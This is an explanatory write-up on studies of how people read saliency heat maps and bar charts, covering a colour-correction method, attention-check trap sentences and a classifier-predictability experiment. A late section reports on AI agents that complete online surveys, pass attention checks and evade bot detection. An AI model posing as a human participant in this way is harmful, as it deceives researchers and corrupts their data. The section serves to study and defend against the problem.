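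Schuff and colleagues compared display formats only on English reviews, so their results can't show whether bar charts would remove the effect of word length in German, which has words as long as "Wasserkraftwerken". Adding a bar chart group in both languages would test this.

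## Heat map, corrected colours and bar chart compared

In all the studies so far, participants saw the scores as a red heat map. Schuff and colleagues ran a third experiment to test whether another display would distort the ratings less. They compared the plain heat map with a bar chart and with a heat map whose colours they had adjusted to cancel the distortions from the review study. The bar chart removed the effect of word length. The corrected colours brought no clear improvement and seem to have added new distortions.

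### Every participant used all three displays

The researchers recruited 60 people who had not taken part in the review study and drew another 150 sentences from the same pool of English reviews. Each participant saw 50 sentences in each of the three displays and rated one word per sentence, which produced 9,000 ratings. The researchers balanced the order of the displays across participants. There are six possible orders, so ten people could see each one.

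This time the scores came from a real sentiment classifier, so the colours participants saw were now related to the words. The researchers computed the scores with integrated gradients, using 30 steps to approximate the integral.

The researchers had everyone use all three displays because people rate very differently. If 20 people had seen only bars and 20 others only heat maps, a few generous raters in one group could have made the displays appear to differ. When the same person uses all three, a tendency to rate high affects every display alike.

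Seeing one display may change how people read the next. Someone who has just rated 50 sentences shaded in deep reds may find the plain heat map pale and give lower ratings. Consistent with this, ratings depended on the order of the displays for the plain heat map (p = 0.004) and the corrected one (p < 0.0001), but not detectably for the bars (p = 0.56). A possible explanation is that people judge a shade against the shades they remember, whereas a bar has its own scale. Schuff and colleagues don't report which orders raised or lowered the ratings.

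Balancing the orders helps only if the displays influence each other equally. If corrected colours make later plain ones look pale, but plain colours don't affect later corrected ones, the comparison is still biased. Using only the first 50 ratings from each person would avoid the problem but leave about 20 people and 1,000 ratings per display. The researchers released their data, so others could run this check.

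All participants saw the sentences in the same order, whereas the review study used a random order. The fixed order makes the comparison between displays fairer, because each display appears equally often in every part of the sequence. But it also means that a rise in the ratings towards the end could come from the sentences themselves, a problem the random order avoided.

### Why bars might be easier to read

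The experiment displayed vertical bars in a separate area, with 0 marked at the bottom and 1 at the top. Schuff and colleagues expected the marked ends of the scale to give readers a reference point and the equal width of the bars to remove the advantage of long words.

Research on how people read charts gives some support to both expectations. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked ten ways of showing a number by how accurately people can read it. Position along a common scale, as with the tops of neighbouring bars, ranks first. Length is tied for third, area is fourth, and shading and colour saturation are last. In their experiments, participants estimated what percentage one value was of a larger one. The average error was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when participants compared lengths without a common baseline as when they compared positions.

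Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk, with 50 people judging each chart. They found the same order of accuracy, and people still judged position significantly more accurately than length. This is useful here because Schuff and colleagues recruited for the review study from the same platform, where researchers cannot control participants' screens or lighting.

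Neither experiment tested colour as a way of showing values. Cleveland and McGill ranked it last based on their own reasoning and earlier work on perception. Later summaries tend to leave this out. For example, *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) describes the whole ranking, including colour's last place, as an empirical result.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested colour in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*. They showed 105 people one mark at a time and asked for its value from 0 to 100. Their published error figures include a constant of one eighth. Without it, the typical error was about 9 points for a position measured from a fixed end, which is close to reading one bar, and about 15 points for the saturation of red. Participants showed no special sensitivity near full saturation, so the strongest red did not serve as a reference point. This agrees with Schuff and colleagues'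 suspicion that heat map readers lack a reference point at the top of the scale.

The red scale in that experiment ran from grey to red, while the heat map runs from white to red and so also changes in lightness. Judgements of lightness were even less accurate, with a typical error of about 21 points, but that scale ran from black to white. Lee and colleagues also caution that part of the advantage of position comes from the reference points on the screen. Adding a colour legend beside the heat map might therefore reduce some of the difference, but Schuff and colleagues didn't test this.

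The old ranking may not apply to every use of a display. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed people two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second and asked them to redraw the values from memory. The ranking did not hold, even for two values, and the number of values mattered far more than the type of display. The paper also describes earlier studies in which people judged averages at least as well from colour as from position. A reader who wants a quick impression of a whole review may therefore lose nothing by using a heat map. The participants here had the different task of judging one word while the display stayed on the screen.

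Cleveland and McGill's discussion of shaded maps comes closest to the problem of word length. On a map that shades each American state by its murder rate, Texas stands out and Rhode Island is hard to see, because the amount of black depends on the state's size as well as its rate. In a heat map, the amount of red also depends on both the word's score and its number of letters. To fix the problem on maps, Cleveland and McGill gave each state a small bar inside a frame of the same size.

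The frame also makes high values easier to compare. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of what they compare. Bars with heights of 0.90 and 0.95 differ by less than 6%. Because the frame marks the top of the scale, readers can also compare the empty spaces above the bars, which measure 0.10 and 0.05, so one is twice as large as the other.

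Bars also have a drawback. Cleveland and McGill found that people compared two bars less accurately as the distance between them grew. In reviews of up to 11 tokens, all the bars are close together, but in a display of a hundred words, the bars a reader needs to compare could be far apart.

### How the colour correction works

The corrected heat map relies on the ordinal GAMM from the review study, which uses a word's colour and other properties to predict how important people will think it is. The procedure makes a word paler if the model predicts that people will overrate it, and darker if the model predicts that they will underrate it.

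This requires a standard for what the rating should be, although no importance rating is correct in itself. Schuff and colleagues chose a fixed reference word and asked what rating it would get with the same score. The procedure calculates

$$p = u(s, x), \qquad p_{\text{ref}} = u(s_0, x_{\text{ref}}), \qquad b = p - p_{\text{ref}} .$$

Here $u$ is the model's prediction on the latent scale, averaged over all 7,500 combinations of the review study's 50 participants and 150 sentences. The word's current score is $s$, its original score is $s_0$, and $x$ stands for its other properties, such as length and saliency rank. The reference word's properties are $x_{\text{ref}}$. A positive bias $b$ means that the model predicts people will overrate the word compared with the reference word.

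The procedure then moves the score a little in the direction that should reduce the bias:

$$s \leftarrow s - \alpha\left(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\right)^2 \operatorname{sgn}(b)$$

Here, $k$ is the current round, $n$ is the total number of rounds, and $\alpha$ is the size of the first step. The term $\operatorname{sgn}(b)$ is 1 for a positive bias and −1 for a negative one, so only the direction of the bias matters. The procedure sets any new score below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

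Take the word "but" from the soup review, with its score of 0.30. Suppose that the model predicts 3.4 for it and 4.0 for the reference word. The bias is −0.6, so the word needs a stronger colour. The researchers don't state the value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100 rounds, the first step is

$$0.30 - 0.05 \cdot (1-0)^2 \cdot (-1) = 0.35 .$$

If each increase of 0.1 in the score raises the prediction by 1 unit, the first three rounds look like this:

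| Round | Score before | $p$ | $p_{\text{ref}}$ | Bias | Step | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 3.40 | 4.00 | −0.60 | +0.050 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 3.90 | 4.00 | −0.10 | +0.049 | 0.399 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 4.39 | 4.00 | +0.39 | −0.048 | 0.351 |

The score overshoots in the second round and comes back in the third. Because the steps keep shrinking, it settles near 0.36, where the predicted bias is zero. The reference prediction stays at 4.0 because it uses the original score.

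The procedure can't calculate each word's final colour separately, because changing one score can change the saliency ranks of the other words. It therefore adjusts each word slightly in turn, then repeats the process. In one example from the paper, "many thanks 2scompany ...", 100 rounds made "thanks" paler and the other three tokens darker.

### An unusual reference word

Schuff and colleagues wanted a neutral reference word, so that the correction would not make the whole text darker or paler. They generated 10,001 random combinations of properties, had the model predict a latent value for each at a score of 0.5, and used the combination with the median prediction as the reference.

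The result is a strange word with 24.6 letters and a strongly negative sentiment, placed near the beginning of a sentence of about four words and shown late in the experiment. Its normalised saliency rank of 0.11 is impossible in a four-word sentence, where the darkest word has a rank of 0.25. The researchers point out that impossible values do no harm because the word serves only as a reference point.

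The length is a more serious problem. The researchers removed all ratings of words with 20 or more letters before fitting the model, so its prediction for a word of 24.6 letters is an extrapolation.

The reference word may not be neutral either. A median over random combinations differs from the median over real words, which are much shorter and mostly unemotional. In the review study, ratings were higher for emotional words, short sentences, dark ranks and late sentences. The reference word has all four properties, and probably only its length lowers the prediction. If this prediction is too high, most real words will seem underrated and the procedure will darken them.

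### What "removed bias" measures

To illustrate the correction, the paper gives a percentage of "removed bias" for each example: 94.9% for "Great people !", 100% for "Horrible service .", 84.3% for "I remain unhappy ." and 76.3% for the single word "Rubbish". These figures are predictions from a single model, which is used to estimate the bias, choose the new colours and estimate how much bias is left.

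A value of 100% therefore means that the model predicts no remaining bias. If its predictions for very long words are wrong, for instance, the correction will be wrong too and can still reach 100%. The model was also trained on random scores, while the experiment applied the correction to integrated gradients. Only the new participants' ratings can show whether the correction worked.

Even if the correction worked, a word's shade would no longer reliably show its score. Two words with the same score could get different shades, and a word could become darker than a neighbour with a higher score. Someone who carefully compared the shades, as some participants in the review study did, would then draw the wrong conclusion about the original scores.

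### Higher and lower ratings overall

The display affected how high the ratings were (F = 35.45, p < 0.0001). Compared with the plain heat map, bars lowered the expected latent value by 0.60 and corrected colours raised it by 1.11. The cut points in this experiment are −1, 0.95, 2.37, 3.67, 5.06 and 6.83. Assuming logistic noise as before, a word that averages 4.0 in the plain heat map would average about 3.6 with bars and 4.8 with corrected colours.

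A uniform shift leaves comparisons within a display unchanged, so it is not a distortion in itself. Schuff and colleagues don't explain the lower ratings for bars. The empty space above a bar may lower ratings by showing how far the score is from the maximum, which a medium red doesn't show.

Ratings were higher with corrected colours mainly at low scores. The choice of reference word could explain this, since it probably made the procedure darken most words, and pale words could darken the most.

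Ratings rose with the score in a similar way for bars and for the plain heat map, which the researchers found remarkable for such different displays. People may still have read the bars more precisely, as research on chart reading would predict. The statistical model can't show whether ratings of equal scores varied less with bars, because it uses the same cut points and the same amount of noise for all three displays. Comparing the spread of the ratings would test this.

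### Which distortions disappeared

The table shows the p value for each factor, with the review study for comparison:

| Factor | Review study, random scores | Plain heat map | Bar chart | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Saliency rank | < 0.0001 | 0.0002 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Word length | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
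| Word frequency | 0.11 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Display index | 0.0001 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Sentence length | 0.0001 | 0.23 | 0.90 | < 0.0001 |
| Sentiment polarity | 0.0065 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Word position | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Capitalization | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Long words probably received higher ratings in heat maps because of their larger patch of colour rather than their meaning. The bar chart shows the same words with equal areas, and there the curve for word length is practically flat (0.0009 effective degrees of freedom). People could also have paid less attention to the words because the bars were separate from the text, but word frequency still affected their ratings, so they had not stopped responding to the words altogether.

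With corrected colours, word length still affected the ratings, but the curve had a different shape. Schuff and colleagues call this effect equally distorting. The evidence for it is weaker than for the plain heat map, because a p value of 0.02 is unremarkable among 30 tests.

The researchers consider the correction successful for display index because its curve is flat with corrected colours. But display index had no significant effect in the plain heat map (p = 0.26), so the study had not established a distortion for the correction to remove. The sentences also appeared in a fixed order, which makes even a visible trend hard to attribute to practice.

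Corrected colours did worse on several other factors. Sentence length had no detectable effect in the plain heat map but a very clear one after the correction. Sentiment and capitalization also became significant at the 5% level, although neither met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017 for 30 tests. The correction was supposed to cancel the effects of sentence length and sentiment, among other influences. It may have overcorrected for them, since sentence length had little effect on these participants to begin with.

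### Are the differences between displays significant?

Showing that the displays differ requires comparing the curves directly. The p values in the table aren't enough, just as separate p values weren't enough to show a difference between English and German.

In their appendix, Schuff and colleagues plot the bars and the corrected colours against the plain heat map and mark regions of significant difference. They discuss only one of these plots in the text. With practice, ratings of the bars seemed to fall while ratings of the plain heat map seemed to rise, but the two curves did not differ significantly, so the opposite trends may be due to chance.

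The main argument for bars is the result on word length, which is based on separate curves for each display. The contrast is large, with a p value below 0.0001 for the plain heat map and a flat curve for the bars, so a real difference is likely. Its size is less certain because the fitting procedure flattens weak curves completely, so an effect too weak to detect looks like exactly zero in the plot.

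Only the overall rating level has a direct test in the text, and it does differ between displays.

### Readers compare bars as well

The effect of saliency rank remained significant in all three displays. Participants rated a word differently depending on how its score compared with the other scores in the sentence. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to reduce this effect because each bar has a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

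Colour perception alone is therefore unlikely to cause the effect, because bars of a single colour can't make each other look paler. Deliberate comparison, which two participants described in the review study, could also produce the effect with bars. Perception could still contribute, because McColeman and colleagues cite evidence that surrounding values also affect how people judge and remember bars.

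Comparing words within one review can be sensible, but comparing "wonderful" across two reviews could mislead readers, because the same score may seem higher in one than in the other. Bars don't solve that problem, even though they always show the same scale.

### What persisted with a real classifier

Word length and saliency rank still had effects in the plain heat map when the colours came from integrated gradients, so these effects are not just a reaction to the meaningless colours of the review study. Word length had a significant effect in all three experiments by Schuff and colleagues.

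The effects of display index, sentence length and sentiment were no longer significant. The plain heat map received 3,000 ratings, compared with 7,442 in the review study, which makes the estimates roughly 1.6 times less precise. Sentiment came close to significance, and its effect is harder to detect with a real classifier because integrated gradients should often give emotional words strong colours, leaving fewer pale emotional words and dark neutral ones to compare.

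Word frequency had a significant effect for the first time, in all three displays. The cause is uncertain because Schuff and colleagues don't interpret the effect and the scores are no longer independent of the words. Rare words might seem more important to readers, or the classifier might tend to give these words scores for which the fitted colour curve is slightly wrong.

The relation between score and rating also differed from sentence to sentence (p < 0.0001). The review study gave no clear evidence of this (p = 0.23), but the German study did (p = 0.009), so such differences can also arise with random colours. Real scores may still add to them, because with random colours everyone saw a different colouring of the same sentence, and the peculiarities of any one colouring averaged out. Integrated gradients produce the same scores for a sentence every time, so any misleading combination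 of words and colours would affect every reader who sees it.

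## Trap sentences and other checks for inattentive raters

The ratings are only useful if participants looked at the sentence before they clicked, so both the review study and the Wikipedia study included trap sentences to check this. These catch most people who click at random throughout. They work less well against people who lose interest partway, and they can't detect someone who reads every sentence but ignores the colours.

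### What a trap looks like and where it appears

A trap sentence appears on the same rating screen as the ordinary sentences, but it has a correct answer. An invented example is "Please choose button 2 this time ." Someone who clicks without reading will probably choose another button. Making the trap look like an ordinary sentence matters because an obvious test on a separate page might make people attentive for that page only.

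Each participant saw three trap sentences at random positions in the last two thirds of the experiment, roughly after the 50th sentence. Schuff and colleagues used them to identify people who click through the screens to collect the payment, and to filter out noisy ratings from people whose attention fades towards the end.

Placing the checks late suits the second aim but leaves the first 50 ratings unchecked. This may be a small loss, since people are probably most attentive at the start. It matters most when estimating the effect of display index, which requires comparing early ratings with late ones.

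### Who failed the traps

The three groups of Mechanical Turk workers had very different failure rates:

| | English reviews | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 51 | 76 | 36 |
| Excluded because of traps | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| People analysed | 50 | 64 | 36 |
| Condition for staying | not specified | correct answers to the traps | correct answers to the traps |
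| Required work record | none mentioned | 5,000 approved tasks, 95% approval | 5,000 approved tasks, 95% approval |
| Pay for excluded people | not mentioned | full | full |

The one worker excluded from the English review study had failed all three traps, and the other 50 passed all three. Excluding anyone who failed even one trap would therefore have removed the same person. Schuff and colleagues mention no failed traps in the German study or the comparison of displays.

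*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* describes a stricter rule that included only workers who answered the hidden checks correctly. This removed 12 people, or 15.8% of the group with random scores, and their ratings, about 1,800 in total. The paper doesn't report how many checks each of the 12 failed.

The difference between the two Wikipedia groups is hard to explain. If the 12 failures had been spread at random among all 112 people, the chance of none occurring in the group of 36 would be only about 0.7%. Both groups had to meet the same requirements and read the same kind of sentences. Random colours may have discouraged some people by making the task seem pointless, but only one person failed on the English reviews, which also had random colours.

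It is also possible that some of the 12 accounts belonged to the same person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs. One careless person with several accounts would produce several failures, and the calculation above would not apply because it treats failures as independent.

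Requiring workers to have a good record on past tasks offers limited protection against inattentive rating. A worker with 5,000 approved tasks is experienced, but may also have learned to look out for traps. The approval rate depends on whether earlier clients accepted the work, and a client can hardly reject an opinion or an importance rating as wrong. Someone who buys an account presumably also gets its record.

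The Wikipedia researchers paid workers an average of US$8.95 an hour, including those they excluded, so an honest worker who misread one trap lost no money. But full payment also removes a financial reason to be careful. Withholding it would give workers a stronger reason to watch for traps, but they could do that without reading the ordinary sentences carefully.

### What three traps can catch

Suppose that each trap demands one particular button out of seven. A person who clicks at random passes one trap with a probability of 1/7. For three traps, the probabilities are

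$$P(\text{pass all}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^3 \approx 0.3\%, \qquad P(\text{fail all}) = \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^3 \approx 63\% .$$

An attentive rater can also fail a trap sentence by mistake. If this happens with 5% of traps, the probability of failing at least one of three is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%.

Many careless people probably fall between these extremes. Someone who reads half of the sentences and clicks at random on the others passes a trap with a probability of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac17 = \tfrac47$. The three kinds of participant would have these results:

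| Traps failed | Clicks at random | Reads half the sentences | Attentive, 5% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 18.7% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 42.0% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 31.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 7.9% | 0.01% |

The choice of exclusion rule then determines who stays:

| Exclude people who fail | Random clickers kept | Half-readers kept | Attentive people lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one trap | 0.3% | 19% | 14% |
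| at least two traps | 5.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| all three traps | 37% | 92% | 0.01% |

Excluding only people who fail all three traps would keep more than a third of random clickers and nearly all half-readers. Excluding people after one failure would remove almost all random clickers, but also one attentive person in seven. Excluding people after two failures looks like a reasonable compromise if random clicking is the main worry.

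More traps would separate the groups better. With five traps and removal at the second failure, only 0.2% of random clickers and 29% of half-readers would stay, and the study would lose 2.3% of attentive people. This would add only two sentences to a series of 150.

Each trap should also require a different button. A person who always clicks 4 would pass three traps if they all required a 4, but at most one if each required a different number.

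In the English review study, the choice of rule made no difference. The remaining 50 people passed all 150 traps, which is good evidence that they were reading. If they had each had a 5% chance of failing any given trap, the chance of them passing all 150 would be about 0.05%. There were probably few half-readers among them, because for every half-reader who passes all three traps, about four other half-readers should fail at least one.

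The 12 exclusions in the Wikipedia study are more ambiguous. If 76 attentive people each missed 5% of traps by mistake, about 11 would fail at least one, so honest mistakes alone could explain almost all the exclusions. But the 36 people who saw SHAP scores passed all their traps, which would happen only 0.4% of the time at that error rate. Attentive people therefore seem to miss fewer than 5% of traps, so most of the 12 were probably careless to some degree.

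Traps are least effective at catching people who stop paying attention late. For example, a participant might read carefully up to sentence 120 and then click at random. Each of the three traps has a 30% chance of appearing in the last 30 sentences, where the participant would fail it with a probability of 6/7. The participant would have about a 59% chance of failing at least one trap, but less than a 2% chance of failing all three. A rule that excludes only people who fail all three would therefore rarely catch fading attention, which was one of the two reasons for using traps.

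### What careless ratings do to the results

Random clicks average 4, whatever the colour of the word. If a share $q$ of all ratings comes from random clicks, the average rating for a given display is

$$\bar{y} = (1-q)\,m + 4q ,$$

where $m$ is the average rating from attentive people. Suppose that attentive people give a pale word an average of 2 and a dark word an average of 6. With 10% random clicks, the averages become 2.2 and 5.8, so the difference shrinks from 4 points to 3.6.

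Random clicks shrink distortions in the same proportion. If attentive people rate long words 0.3 points higher than short ones of the same colour, the difference would fall to 0.27 with 10% of clicks random. Random clicks can't create such a difference, because they don't depend on the word. Any random clickers who passed the trap sentences would therefore have made the effect of word length look smaller than it is.

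If attention fades, $q$ grows during the experiment, so ratings of pale words would rise towards 4 and ratings of dark words would fall towards it. This probably doesn't explain why ratings in the English review study rose overall. Average ratings there ran from about 2.0 for the palest words to 6.6 for the darkest, so the overall average was probably a little above 4, and random clicks would have lowered it. But fading attention could have contributed to the interaction between saliency score and display index, because people would respond less to colour as the experiment went on.

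Careless answers can follow a pattern. A participant might glance at the screen, notice a large red patch and click a high number. This would exaggerate the effect of word length, and trap sentences would catch such participants only by chance. It's debatable whether a study should exclude them, because people who use heat maps at work may glance at the maps in much the same way.

### Reading the text without the colours

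A trap sentence tests whether people read the text, but the study is about whether they understand the colours. The German participant who rated a verb 5 because it gives the sentence its meaning had clearly read the sentence, and would have passed any trap even if they never looked at the shade of red.

The reverse mistake is also possible. The question on the rating screen names the word to rate, so a participant can find that word, judge its shade and click without reading the rest of the sentence. This is an efficient way to rate a word in an ordinary sentence, and the heat map encourages it. But if the sentence is a trap that contains an instruction, the same participant would rate the colour and fail the check.

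Such people pay little attention to what the sentence means, so emotional words or grammatical roles should hardly affect their ratings. Excluding them would bias the results by making the remaining participants seem more influenced by meaning than the whole group was. At most one person could have been excluded for this reason in the English review study, but up to 12 could have been in the Wikipedia study.

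Researchers could check whether raters see the colours by asking a separate question with a clear answer, such as "Which word has the strongest colour?" This would also reveal faulty screens and some problems with colour vision. It would be safer than excluding anyone who gives a low rating to a pure red word among white ones, because a low rating can reflect an opinion about the model. The participant who gave a red full stop a 3 had seen the colour but doubted that a full stop could matter. Excluding people like this would remove the responses that the study set out to find.

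### Fast and slow answers

Schuff and colleagues also removed the 0.7% of English ratings that took a minute or longer. The reviews were so short that something had probably interrupted these participants. The German study used only this time filter and kept ratings of words with 20 or more characters.

This filter doesn't catch people who click too fast, who are the more obvious worry. The Wikipedia researchers probably made a mistake, as noted earlier, when they described a filter for answers under a minute. Schuff's dissertation again gives the limit for the review study as 60 seconds or more.

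A sensible minimum time per rating is difficult to set. At a typical reading speed of about four words per second, a five-word review takes a little over a second to read, and an experienced participant needs little more time to judge a shade and click. A 16-word Wikipedia sentence takes about four seconds to read. A three-second minimum could therefore remove many careful ratings of short reviews while keeping careless ratings of long sentences.

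Researchers could instead compare each person's times for short and long sentences. People who read should take longer over the long ones, while people who click without reading should take about the same time for both. This comparison wouldn't single out people who judge only the colour of the named word, but it would at least separate them from people who read the text. In tasks with correct answers, researchers can also check whether quick answers are less accurate, but they can't do this with importance ratings.

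### Modelling inattention instead of excluding people

The random slopes in the statistical model offer some protection if a careless rater stays in the data. Someone who clicks without looking would have an almost flat slope, so the model can attribute the weak response to that person instead of treating it as noise in everyone's ratings.

This protection is incomplete because random clicks still weaken the curves that all participants share, those for word length and the other factors. The model also gives random clicks the same weight as careful ratings, because it assumes the same amount of noise for everyone. Random clicks over the seven buttons have a standard deviation of 2 rating points, about twice the noise that the English model assumes.

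A more direct approach would be to estimate how often each participant clicks at random. If participant $p$ does so with probability $q_p$, the probability of rating $k$ becomes

$$P(y = k) = (1-q_p)\,P_{\text{model}}(k) + \frac{q_p}{7} .$$

A careful person would have a $q_p$ near 0, and a random clicker would have one near 1. The model would then give less weight to ratings from careless people without a strict cutoff. The trap results could help estimate $q_p$, since someone who fails a trap is more likely to be clicking at random. One weakness of this method is that a participant with unusual but sincere opinions may also produce ratings that look random.

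### When exclusions change the question

Excluding raters who fail trap sentences changes which people the results apply to. These raters may be more tired, less fluent in English or more used to skimming, as are some people who use heat maps in practice. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how careful readers interpret colours, but the results may be misleading if they are used to predict what happens when a busy employee checks a classifier.

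The size of the problem depends on how many people are excluded and how different they are. Suppose the 64 people kept in the Wikipedia study rated long words 0.3 points higher than short ones. If the 12 excluded people showed no such difference, the average difference for all 76 would be 0.25 points. If they rated long words a full point higher, it would be 0.41. Long words would be rated higher in both cases, but the more tentative effects of neighbouring words could become significant or disappear.

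Reporting the analysis with and without exclusions would show whether this happens. Neither rating study does so in its main results. In the review study, excluding one worker out of 51 could hardly have changed much. The comparison would be more informative for the Wikipedia study, where nearly one person in six was excluded and several effects had p values just under 0.05. Fixing the exclusion rule before collecting data would also help, because nobody could then choose it after seeing which version gives the clearer result.

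Excluding inattentive raters can also distort a comparison between displays. If bar charts bored more people than heat maps did, and more people failed the traps as a result, those left in the bar chart group would be unusually patient. Schuff and colleagues avoided this problem by showing every participant all three displays, so that excluding a person removes their ratings of all three.

### AI agents that pass attention checks

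Trap sentences assume that a participant who follows the instruction is a person paying attention, but language models also follow written instructions well. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that takes surveys by itself and described it in PNAS in 2025. In his abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he calls it untenable to assume "that a coherent response is a human response". According to the Association for Psychological Science, the agent's answers were indistinguishable from a human's and evaded detection.

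*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that older checks are vulnerable because researchers designed them to catch inattention and misunderstanding, but agents such as OpenAI's Operator can navigate a website, interpret its instructions and submit a form. A rating study is easy for these agents to complete because every answer is a click on a scale.

Asking people to explain their answers used to be the recommended defence. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that bots could easily answer multiple-choice questions and rating scales, but that researchers expected to recognise bots' written answers. Language models have weakened this defence too. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* (2025) cites a study in which AI-generated texts were recognised only 40%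 of the time.

It's less clear how often this happens in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study funded by Prolific, which recruits research participants. Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, the platform used in the English rating studies.

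In a preliminary test, the tool had correctly identified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans. However, a tool that wrongly flags 1% of humans would still have about a 29% chance of making no mistakes on 124 human surveys. The few flagged responses from the 12 companies could therefore all be false alarms, though false alarms can't plausibly explain the 16% on Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and hasn't made the tool available to outside researchers, so they can't verify the results.

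Most of the flagged responses showed low consistency and comprehension. Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author and a Prolific employee, attributed them to simple scripted bots of a kind that has existed for decades. The AI chatbots that his team tested did better than humans on nearly all measures. Trap sentences should still catch most scripted bots that click without interpreting the text, but they would probably miss a modern AI agent, which a researcher might mistake for an unusually careful participant.

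Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood*, which PNAS rejected, that critics have mixed up three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a recruitment platform without human involvement. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent inside a platform would also need a believable account history and would have to evade checks on its device and its behaviour across many surveys. Gordon co-wrote the reply and another co-author previously advised Prolific, so it isn't independent of the industry it defends.

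An account's history also offers less protection where people trade accounts, as they do on Mechanical Turk, because someone could buy an established account and let an agent do the work. The Association for Psychological Science describes evidence that many apparent bots are people in other countries who speak little English and want the payment. A trap sentence may catch them if they don't understand the instruction, but they can now ask an AI to translate it.

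The published rating studies are unlikely to contain answers from such agents. Schuff and colleagues presented the review study in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the Wikipedia study followed in 2023, when agents that could reliably operate a website were not yet widely available. If the studies were repeated today, an agent could read each word's exact saturation from the page's code, so the larger patch of red behind a longer word would not affect its ratings. Those ratings would follow the scores closely and make the distortions in human ratings look smaller. If 16% of the ratings came from agents unaffected by word length, a difference of 0.3 points among humans would shrink to about 0.25.

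Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch now rely on lasting participant identities, records of past behaviour, device checks and searches for unusual patterns across surveys. Researchers can also add their own checks. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study that tracked copying and pasting on a page with an open question. Of the Prolific participants, 45% did at least one of the two. Copying doesn't prove that someone used AI, and the method is of little use for tasks where participants only click on numbers.

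*Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* recommends considering several ways of recruiting people, since each reaches a different group. For a study of heat maps, researchers could collect most ratings online and have a smaller group complete the same task in a supervised room. If word length and saliency rank had similar effects in both groups, those effects would probably not be due to undetected bots or careless workers. Researchers could also use the supervised group to measure how often attentive people fail a trap, instead of assuming that 5% do.

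## Heat maps, bar charts and no explanation: can readers predict the classifier?

The rating studies had no group without highlights. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 Mechanical Turk workers, first described in Schuff's dissertation, that included one. It tested whether readers learn anything from a display that they wouldn't have worked out from the classifier's decisions alone. Participants studied examples of a classifier's decisions and then guessed its decisions for new sentences. Those who had seen heat maps or bar charts did not guess significantly better than those who had seen only text.

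### A classifier that adds up word scores

The classifier uses SentiWordNet, a dictionary that gives favourable words a positive score and unfavourable words a negative one. The classifier adds up the scores of all the words in a sentence and labels the sentence positive if the sum is above zero, and negative otherwise. The displays show each word's score without its sign, so −0.6 appears as 0.6.

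These scores are faithful because the classifier uses nothing else. The researchers wanted to rule out participants guessing badly because the scores misdescribed the model, which could have happened with a neural network.

The rule also makes errors that a reader can learn to expect. One of the examples was "Not bad!". If "not" has a score of −0.6 and "bad" a score of −0.7 (invented numbers), the sum is

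$$-0.6 + (-0.7) = -1.3 .$$

The classifier labels this mild praise negative, because it counts "not" as one more unfavourable word instead of letting it reverse "bad". It also fails to recognise the "not" inside contractions such as "don't". With an invented score of 0.4 for "like", four of the examples work out as follows:

| Sentence | Sum | Decision | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I like it!" | 0.4 | positive | yes |
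| "I do not like it!" | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | negative | yes |
| "I don't like it!" | 0.4 | positive | no |
| "Not bad!" | −0.6 − 0.7 = −1.3 | negative | no |

The table shows the classifier's actual decisions. A reader who has noticed the pattern can predict that the classifier will also label "Not too bad at all!" negative, which it does.

### Eight groups of 25

Each participant belonged to one of eight groups:

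| Display | Without a box | With a box for trying one's own sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 25 | 25 |
| Heat map | 25 | 25 |
| Bar chart | 25 | 25 |
| No explanation, medium noise | 25 | – |
| No explanation, high noise | 25 | – |

In the noisy groups, the classifier added a random number to each word's score before summing, so it could label the same sentence differently at different times. The random numbers had a standard deviation of 0.4 for medium noise and 0.8 for high noise.

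Each participant saw only one format, unlike in the earlier comparison of displays, because someone who learns how the classifier behaves from a heat map will still know it when shown a bar chart.

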